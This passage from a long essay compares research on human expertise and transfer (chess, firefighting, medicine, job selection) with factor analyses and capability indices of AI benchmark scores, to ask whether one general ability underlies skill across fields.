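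De Groot had also found that masters examine better moves than weaker players do, but no more of them, and perhaps fewer. This is a problem for the claim that shared components account for most of the skill in a job. Masters and amateurs both recognise patterns and search ahead. They differ mainly because masters know a huge number of patterns that are useless away from a chessboard.

### Deciding without comparing

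The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar in fire commanders. According to his account, published by the USDA Forest Service, his team asked commanders with about 20 years' experience about their most difficult cases. They had made about 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute, yet they told the researchers that they never made decisions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, although the team had expected them to compare two.

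Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes how this works in what he calls the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander checks whether the situation is of a familiar kind, and looks for more information if it isn't.
2. A familiar situation brings to mind feasible goals, cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, and typical actions. If events contradict the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.
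3. The commander imagines carrying out the most typical action in the present circumstances.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it almost works, the commander adjusts it. If it can't be fixed, the commander imagines the next most typical action.

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He first thought of the usual harness, realised it would not work, and then rejected a second standard piece of equipment. Next he thought of a ladder belt, ran through the rescue in his mind, and went ahead without ever comparing the three options. Many cases are simpler. For example, a commander who sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building just calls for more crews.

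Army officers seem to decide in much the same way. Klein (1989), in *Strategies of Decision Making*, reports on a brigade's planning staff who made 27 decisions in a five-hour exercise, about 20 of them in under a minute. Only one decision showed any sign that the staff had compared options. In one case the operations officer wanted to block a road with mines where it ran through a wood. He considered open ground only after colleagues objected that nobody could direct artillery fire in the wood and that scatterable mines don't work among trees.

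Klein and his colleagues studied more than 150 experienced decision makers, in jobs that included commanding tanks, treating emergency patients and programming computers. Even in unusual incidents, experienced people made roughly 50 to 80 percent of their decisions by recognition, without comparing options. Among novices the share could be as low as 40 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that unrelated jobs have a process in common. The first two steps of the model are pattern recognition, and imagining an action before taking it is a small piece of planning. But much of the evidence consists of people's memories of past incidents, and someone who rejects an option in half a second may not remember it. Klein and MacGregor call their own analysis of decision points "largely inferential". An experiment with chess players supports the model more directly, because the first moves they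 thought of were much better than chance. The Swedish army also tried a planning procedure based on the model, in which staff start from one promising plan and improve it. Its planners worked about 20 percent faster than with the standard procedure, and their plans were somewhat bolder.

The model is less useful for strategy. Klein warns that recognition can't guarantee the best course of action, which matters when an officer has to prepare for the worst that an opponent might do. He recommends a slower comparison of options when conditions are new, the data are abstract or the problem needs a lot of calculation. The patterns are also specific to particular jobs. For example, a fire commander judges the heat of a fire from the colour of the smoke, which is of little use to someone choosing where to cross a river.

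### When experience produces skill

An expert can recognise a situation instantly and be wrong. Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments on errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent years admiring the intuition of firefighters. They expected to disagree when they wrote together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

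Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions, because a baby with a dangerous infection shows early signs and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. A stock trader does not meet the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often suspected that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions usually came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

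Kahneman and Klein draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether experienced people in them perform well. Chess masters, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors belonged to both groups because they were expert at some parts of their work and not at others. For instance, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.

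That is hard to reconcile with the view that pattern recognition is a single ability that a person has more or less of. The auditor presumably uses the same brain on invoices and on fraud, but the two tasks differ in how regular the evidence is and how often someone tells the auditor the right answer. The auditor may not notice the difference, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### The same doctor with different patients

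Medical educators once hoped to find and teach a general skill of clinical problem-solving. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and colleagues at Michigan State University, and another group at McMaster University in Canada, watched doctors and students work through cases. They found a common method, in which people formed a few hypotheses early and then looked for evidence to decide between them. But novices did this as well as experts did. The experts were better because they thought of better hypotheses, and did so sooner.

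*Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (1981) followed 22 students, observing them each year from before their hospital training until their first year after graduating. Each student examined an actor playing a patient, then watched a video of the examination and explained their thinking. The students' diagnoses and treatment decisions improved with training, but most measures of their reasoning process were unrelated to their stage of training. Only one measure of reasoning, a score for the content of their hypotheses, rose with training and was associated with better results. The students already had the general method when they started medical school, and mostly gained medical knowledge there.

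Elstein's group also found that a doctor who diagnosed one case correctly was only slightly more likely than others to get the next one right. The correlations between cases were about 0.1 to 0.3. This is called case specificity. The obvious explanation is that different cases require different knowledge, and a doctor may know much more about hearts than about kidneys.

Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge and clinical problem-solving*, tested that explanation by giving trainee doctors simulated patients, including two actors who presented the same problem. Both cases required the same knowledge, so a trainee who diagnosed one correctly should have diagnosed the other correctly too. Agreement between the two diagnoses was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

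This result makes case specificity harder to interpret. If doctors are so inconsistent on a single problem, correlations between different problems should be low too, so low correlations don't prove that the cases require different knowledge. But the inconsistency doesn't support a strong general skill either, because a doctor who had one should have solved the problem both times. Perhaps small details determine which memories come to mind, so that one actor reminds the trainee of a former patient and the other doesn't. A written test in Belgium, taken by about 120 trainee general practitioners in each of two years, fits this explanation. Whether a trainee answered a question correctly depended more on the particular case than on its topic, although part of that difference may be random error.

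Weak correlations between single cases can still hide a real difference between doctors. Suppose any two cases correlate at r = 0.2. The average score on n cases then correlates with the average on another n cases at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The reliability of a score is 0.2 for one case, 0.71 for ten cases and 0.91 for forty. Over many cases, luck and case-specific knowledge average out, leaving what the cases have in common. On the Belgian test, differences between trainees explained only about 2.5 percent of the variation in single answers, but the total score over 159 questions had a reliability of about 0.8. Medical schools have responded by examining students on many short cases instead of one long one. It would be sensible to judge AI diagnosis the same way.

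To find what the cases share, Paul Wimmers and colleagues compared statistical models of how students' final scores in ten clinical disciplines were related. The correlations were low to moderate, as Elstein would have expected, but specific knowledge alone didn't explain them. The students also needed some ability common to the disciplines. In a different clinical examination, Mattick and colleagues attributed 43 to 54 percent of the variation in scores to content-specific factors and 13 to 16 percent to transferable skills.

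So a general component probably exists within medicine, but it looks like the smaller part of the skill. It may not be reasoning, because students who work hard, stay calm in examinations or talk easily to patients would also tend to do well in all ten disciplines. The analysis also covers only medicine, where the disciplines share anatomy, drugs and a way of interviewing patients. It doesn't show whether a good diagnostician would be good at a task outside medicine, such as planning a river crossing.

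### Whether practice carries over

Training people on one task and testing them on another can show whether the two tasks share a component. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have identical elements. For example, learning to drive one car helps with driving another because the pedals and the rules of the road are the same. By this theory, near transfer (to similar tasks) should be common and far transfer (to dissimilar ones) should be rare.

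The theory resembles the argument about common components, but its predictions vary widely with what counts as an element. A year of chess should make children better at mathematics if "planning" is an element, but not if the elements are as small as a particular arrangement of pawns.

*Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments that gave children chess lessons, music lessons or exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. All three appeared to raise scores on school subjects and mental tests, chess by 0.34 standard deviations, music by 0.16 and memory exercises by 0.12. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average child past about a tenth of the other children.

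Most of this disappears in better experiments. Children who start a new activity may do better because they are excited, or because everyone expects them to improve. To allow for this, a researcher can give the comparison group some other new activity. The gains, again in standard deviations, depended heavily on whether researchers did so:

| Training and test | Comparison group with no new activity | Comparison group with another activity |
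|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, tested on other abilities | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory exercises, tested on other abilities | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory exercises, tested on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Near transfer, shown in the bottom row, is almost as large in the better-designed studies. Only one chess study gave the comparison group another activity, and its gain was 0.10. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, later pooled meta-analyses that also covered adults, older people and video games. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero.

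The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data from another meta-analysis, which Sala and Gobet published in 2020, and finds a small but statistically significant gain of 0.23. Its main objection is that the comparison was unfair, because Sala and Gobet left out near-transfer results for the children who took music lessons but kept them for the comparison groups. A comparison group that does language exercises and then takes a language test has practised for the test, so music lessons can look useless even if they do some good. This objection is reasonable, and music may be a modest exception. But a gain of 0.23 is still about half the near transfer from memory exercises, and far too small to give a musician the skills of a mathematician.

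These experiments mostly measure the effects of lessons on children. None has randomly assigned people to ten years of training in one profession, such as medicine, and then tested them in another, such as military planning. Some skills clearly do help in many fields. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and engineering because all three involve reading, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted. But the experiments are evidence against the more ambitious idea that hard mental exercise of one kind strengthens a general faculty for other kinds.

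### General ability and job performance

Despite the poor transfer, Sala and Gobet found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability. Stronger players also tend to have better reasoning, memory and vocabulary than weaker ones. This fits the correlations among mental abilities that Alexander compared with strength. Nearly all mental tests correlate positively with each other. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, a single number for each person chosen to account for as much of the shared variation as possible. If a vocabulary test and a puzzle test each correlate 0.7 with the factor and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other.

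The factor also predicts how well people do their jobs, but psychologists disagree about how strongly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31.

A later article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains the reason. Researchers can usually measure job performance only for people who were hired. If a hospital hires only applicants with very high test scores, those scores will barely predict who does well there, because everyone's scores are similar. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards to estimate what it would be among all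 applicants. The adjustment is right for studies that tested applicants and followed up those who got the job. But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees, who had been chosen mostly on other grounds. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores did, so a large adjustment made the correlation too high.

The new analysis also changed the ranking of what predicts performance:

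| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience in the job | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In data from this century alone, Sackett (2023) found a correlation of only 0.22 between general mental ability and job performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the estimate has dropped from 26 percent of the differences in performance to about 5 percent. Some personnel psychologists dispute the lower figures. But even on Sackett's 2022 numbers, the correlation is above 0.13 in about nine settings out of ten. A modest link in nearly every setting is some evidence that the same ability helps in very different jobs.

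The best predictors are specific to the job, which fits the evidence from chess and medicine. But the table doesn't fully separate knowledge from ability. People who learn quickly will know more about their job by the time anyone tests them, so part of the effect of ability is probably included in the score for job knowledge. Kahneman and Klein's work makes the very weak result for years of experience less surprising, since years without good feedback may teach people very little.

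### How abilities can be correlated but not transfer

People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, even though practice at one thing does little to improve the others. A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose Anna learns everything twice as fast as Ben, and a person's skill in a subject is their learning speed multiplied by their hours of study. Each of them spends 1,000 hours on medicine and 1,000 hours on military planning. Anna ends up with 2,000 units of skill in both subjects and Ben with 1,000 in both. Across people who differ only in learning speed, as these two do, skill in the two subjects is perfectly correlated. If Ben then spends another 1,000 hours on medicine, his skill in medicine rises to 2,000, equal to Anna's, but his skill in planning stays at 1,000.

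In this example, the common component operates during learning, and what people learn does not transfer to other fields. The real general factor may partly work this way. Sala and Gobet think that more able people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it, and that chess does not make them more able.

Tasks can also share a component that doesn't improve with practice. Radiologists and ships' lookouts both need good eyesight, but reading X-rays for ten years won't sharpen anyone's eyes. If human planning relies on a component like this, perhaps working memory capacity, then training experiments would find no far transfer even though different tasks depend on the same component. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a general skill that people can build up than against a shared mechanism.

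The distinction between learning and performing matters for AI. If only a system's way of learning carries over to a new field, as with AlphaGo, the system will still need to learn that field, and a short handbook may not be enough.

### Limits that need not bind a machine

Human experts are narrow partly because expertise takes so long to acquire. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of practice to learn between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Reaching that level in cardiology, military planning and software security would take most of a career. Developers can train one model on all three at once and copy it, so the rarity of people who excel in several professions is very weak evidence that a machine can't. But this doesn't favour the shared-ability explanation, because the model could hold a separate stock of patterns for each field.

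People are also inconsistent, as the trainees with the two actors were. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently just because a formula always gives the same answer to the same evidence. A machine that copied an expert's patterns might therefore outperform the expert without having any ability the expert lacks.

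Poor far transfer may be another human peculiarity, or it may reflect how little training participants received in the experiments. Only experiments on AI training can show whether AI systems also transfer poorly.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, valid cues and feedback, are harder for a machine to get around because they depend on the task rather than the learner. No learner can find valid cues where none exist, although a machine might pick up faint regularities that people have missed. A machine also needs feedback as much as a nurse does, and defended river crossings are too rare to provide much of it.

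Much of what experts know is also unwritten, as the lung specialist's rules for PUFF were. The nurses who could tell that a newborn had a serious infection, sometimes before the blood tests came back positive, could not at first explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of cues. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained on the textbooks of the time might have learned the wrong signs from the chapters on adults. The researchers later turned the list into a training course for new nurses.

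## Whether one ability lies behind AI test scores

Like people, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers have analysed many models' scores on the same benchmarks with the methods psychologists use to find a general factor in people. The results usually look like a single ability, but they would look much the same if developers had been improving many unrelated abilities at once.

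### How two abilities can look like one

Suppose eight models take a test of medical diagnosis and a test of finding flaws in code. Models A to D came out a year before models E to H.

| Model | Diagnosis | Code flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 45 |
| C | 45 | 35 |
| D | 45 | 45 |
| E | 55 | 55 |
| F | 55 | 65 |
| G | 65 | 55 |
| H | 65 | 65 |

Principal component analysis replaces a table like this with a few weighted sums of the scores, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. On a chart with diagnosis scores on the horizontal axis and code scores on the vertical axis, the models form a band from the lower left to the upper right. The first component is the direction in which they spread out most, which here is the diagonal, so both tests get equal weight. The second component is at right angles to the first and reflects the difference between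 a model's two scores.

Each component's share of the variation can be calculated from the scores, which average 50 on both tests. Let x be a model's diagnosis score minus 50, and y its code score minus 50. For model A, both are −15. The total variation is the sum of x² + y² over all eight models, which is 2,000. A model's position along the diagonal is (x + y)/√2, and the squares of these positions add up to 1,800. The first component therefore accounts for 90 percent of the variation, and the second, (x − y)/√2, for the other 10 percent.

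The whole correlation comes from the 20 points that developers added to both scores between generations. Among the four older models, the two that scored 35 on diagnosis scored 35 and 45 on code, and so did the two that scored 45 on diagnosis. Within a generation, then, a diagnosis score doesn't help predict the code score, and the first component's share drops to 50 percent, the lowest possible with two tests. Developers could have added the 20 points by paying doctors to write training examples for one test and programmers to write them for the other, so the correlation doesn't show that the models differ mainly in one general ability.

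The opposite explanation would produce the same table. Each model may have a single ability, worth 40 points in the older models and 60 in the newer ones, with quirks of each test adding or subtracting 5 points.

Real studies use more than two tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Five unrelated tests give 20 percent, and five tests that all correlate at 0.7 give 76 percent.

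### What the scores show

Epoch AI measured how similarly about 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same area and 0.68 for pairs in different areas. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

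These numbers are based on limited data, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch also warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Studies that look for components or factors agree that the first is by far the largest, but disagree about its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covered far fewer models but followed them over time.

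| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Published in 2023 or later | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the effect of release date removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
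| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, so AI models may look even more "general" than people. But the share depends heavily on which tests are included. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short programs. Epoch's set is more varied and includes operating a computer and playing video games, which may be why its first component is smaller.

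A much larger sample doesn't necessarily help. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects, based on 4,272 models tested on 56 subjects from marketing to abstract algebra. About 98 percent of the models were variants that hobbyists and small groups had made from a few base models, so the sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests. All the questions were also multiple-choice with four options. A model that handled this format badly would have done badly in every subject, whatever it knew.

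Krakauer interprets the drop in the first component's share of the variation, from 92 to 64 percent, as a sign of specialisation, because "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived in the last period. These models write out long chains of steps before they answer. But that period contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions. The first component therefore had to account for at least a third of the variation, and even with random scores it would often account for more than half. When Krakauer analysed the new models together with all the earlier ones, the first component still accounted for 93 percent.

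The correlations may also have dropped because the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by late 2024. If every model scores about 90, a few badly worded questions can decide their ranking, and correlations fall even if no model has specialised. The same happens among staff at a hospital that hires only people with high test scores.

Krakauer's correction for release date is more informative. He fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time, then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. In the example with eight models, this would remove the entire correlation. In Krakauer's data the average correlation was still 0.71, so among models released at about the same time, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do better on others. This counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which all developers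 improve everything at the same pace. But a company with more money can buy more chips and training data for every field at once, and its models would then beat their contemporaries in all of them.

Larger models also tend to be better at all kinds of tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 tasks, such as following shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on these tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This result is also hard to interpret, because a larger model might reason better or might just have room for more separate skills.

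Even the number of factors depends on how scores are scaled. Kearns first found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. His revised analysis adjusted for model size and stretched the scale near its ends, so that going from 90 to 95 percent could count for more than going from 50 to 60. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns attributes the original single factor to model size. But stretching the scale without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, so much of the change seems to come from the scale.

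### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI makes practical use of the correlations in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Epoch AI links them through models that took both the older and the newer tests. The index gives each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. In a simple form, the model's expected score is

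1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model 10 points below should score 27 percent. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number fits most of the data fairly well. The median correlation between Epoch's index and the individual benchmarks is 0.90, although for one benchmark it is only 0.46. Some correlation is inevitable because the index includes these benchmarks. A model that is very good in one field can also get a low score. Epoch now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which would be unnecessary if models differed in only one way.

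Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in the scores that the single number does not capture. His second component had high positive weights for office work, operating a computer and managing a factory in a video game, and negative weights for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. He first described it as being good at tasks with many steps but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said it was just Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5.

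Claudiness is only slightly larger than would be expected from random data, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025. Burnham still finds it suggestive because it matches Anthropic's seeming focus on software agents, which write code and carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect of that work.

### Deep and contingent worlds

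Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds would both produce a large first component. In the deep world, developers can raise only one underlying ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work to improve, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models looked more general, because learning to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than programs researchers had built for those tasks.

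The two worlds match the two explanations of the table of eight models, and a correlation can't distinguish them for the same reason. It shows which scores rose together but not why. Correcting for date and size helps only a little, because a newer or larger model usually has more training data, more computing power and better training methods, and any of these could improve one shared ability or a hundred separate ones.

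Other possibilities fall between the two worlds. For example, a model that reads more carefully may improve on most benchmarks. Careful reading is a shared ability, but a smaller one than the argument about doctors and officers depends on.

Burnham thinks developers' spending is better evidence than Claudiness. They pay heavily for specialised training material, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be strange if one kind of training improved everything. But they might buy it even if one ability largely explained the scores, as long as it added a few points on the tasks customers care about most.

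A more direct test would use a benchmark for a task so unusual that no developer had trained for it. If scores on it still followed the general component, the deep world would look more likely. Burnham sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. People also pay most attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so testing models on well-known unusual benchmarks would make them look less general than they are.

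AI could keep improving at nearly everything in both worlds. But in the contingent world somebody has to pay for each improvement, so AI might lag in an obscure kind of engineering with few customers.

### Measuring several abilities

Factor analysis can also miss an ability completely. If all eight models in the example scored 20 on a memory test, the scores would not vary, so no component would reflect memory, even if bad memory were the models' most serious weakness. The ADeLe Team, researchers who want to replace such methods, point out that an ability disappears from the analysis whenever all models have it or all lack it. They think this is partly why studies disagree on the number of factors. One found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another found one, and Burnham found two.

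*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the abilities in advance. It uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover mental operations such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and picking out relevant information. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a description and three sample questions for every level. For example, a question about a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

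The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding many easy questions to the test would raise the model's average score but should not change this number.

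The ratings also predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's ratings. When a question that the model got right was paired with one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher estimate about 84 percent of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81 percent on tasks it had not seen, and 75 percent on entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

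This is good evidence that a short list of demands helps to forecast performance on new material, and six of the scales worked almost as well as the full set. But the forecasts don't depend on models reusing anything across fields. If a model learned chemistry and law from separate material and struggled with long, unusual questions in both, the program could predict its failures just as well. The new benchmarks were still sets of written questions, which are much more alike than a diagnosis and a river crossing.

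The profiles are a better hint that the abilities are separate. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason step by step were better at logic, quantities and finding relevant information, even when they were small. If developers can improve reasoning without adding much knowledge, people might be able to supply the knowledge separately, as the argument's fourth step requires. But the models came from different families and differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effects of size or step-by-step reasoning. The most accurate of the 15 models was o1, which is now old.

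A version of Epoch's index that covers models up to August 2026 gives each model four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark its own mixture of the four. The abilities are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks independently, and answering older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores much better than a single ability does. It also includes estimates for people, who find many of the puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse has often been true for models.

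On this index, the best models are ahead of all groups of human experts in science, although the tests reward broad recall more than research. They have roughly caught up with skilled generalists on long tasks. On abstract puzzles they are probably better than the average person but worse than experts. The axes are less certain than these comparisons suggest, because only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions the calculation produced two different sets of axes. Its designers got a single set by assuming that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

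### The ten-ability profile

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and give up to 10 points for each of ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
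| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. They could not, for example, remember the end of a novel that a user had shown them the day before. Factor analysis of these two models' scores would not have revealed this weakness, because both models share it. An experienced doctor learns from each patient, so the weakness matters for professional work even if a model starts out with more medical knowledge than any doctor.

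Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how one ability can hide the lack of another. A model can search the web when it can't recall a fact, or keep a whole project's code in its context window because it can't remember it from one day to the next. Two models might therefore get the same score on a coding benchmark in different ways, and the one that relies on its context window would have trouble with a project that lasts weeks.

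The profile is more useful than the total. The total gives ten abilities equal weight, which is a choice, and a model with 90 points and no long-term memory could still be badly impaired. Both models are also out of date, and in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the profile still listed only these two. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent. That is plausible, but it is an estimate rather than a measured profile.

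### Looking for the three components

None of these analyses has found pattern recognition, planning or strategy as a separate factor.

The ability to solve abstract puzzles is the closest thing to pattern recognition. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and supplies the missing one. Scores on the picture version barely correlated with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks (0.09). They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, although only six models had scores on both.

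This may reflect a separate ability, or the models may have trouble reading images. Across the study's tests, models did better with text than with pictures, while people found the text version of the matrix puzzles harder. Solving these puzzles also requires finding a rule that the test-taker has not seen before, whereas recognising a heart attack or a castled king depends on having already learned many kinds of case.

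Planning is worth only 1 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, and GPT-5 gets that point. The sample problem is to fit three cities, the available flights and a meeting with a friend into a 14-day trip. Zhou and colleagues have no scale for planning. The long-task axis in the four-axis index surely includes some planning, but it also includes using tools, following instructions and noticing mistakes.

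None of the lists includes strategy. The closest ability on them is understanding other minds, which is worth 2 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 questions to measure it. A model can say where Sally will look for her marble without outwitting her, but a staff officer has to choose a plan that will still work after the defender responds.

The lack of separate factors is only weak evidence against the three components. If almost every benchmark requires some planning, planning would be part of the general factor instead of a separate one. The effects of strategy would be too small to notice if hardly any benchmark requires it. To isolate planning, researchers would need either several tests that depend heavily on it and models that differ in it much more than in anything else, or a way to improve a model's planning without changing its other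 abilities.

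## Whether training in one field improves another

The most direct test of a shared ability is to change it in one field and measure the effect in others. Researchers train a copy of a model on one field only, then test both the copy and the original in other fields. Both have the same size, pretraining and release date, so a consistent difference between their scores must come from the extra training. Psychologists can't test transfer this cleanly, because they can't compare a child who took chess lessons with an identical child who didn't.

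Most of these experiments use a version of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, and an automatic check gives 1 to four of the answers and 0 to the rest. The training procedure subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Each right answer then counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58, and the procedure makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore strengthens what the model already does occasionally, which makes many of the results hard to interpret.

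### What carried over

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a short program will do without running it). They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, and trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one field.

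Qwen readily improved at mathematics, code and science when it trained on other fields. It mostly improved at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on them directly. Even in mathematics and code, its scores rose much more on the easier tests than on the hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any training could bring out that knowledge. If they are right, transfer is weakest in unfamiliar fields, and the argument about doctors and officers depends most on transfer to those fields.

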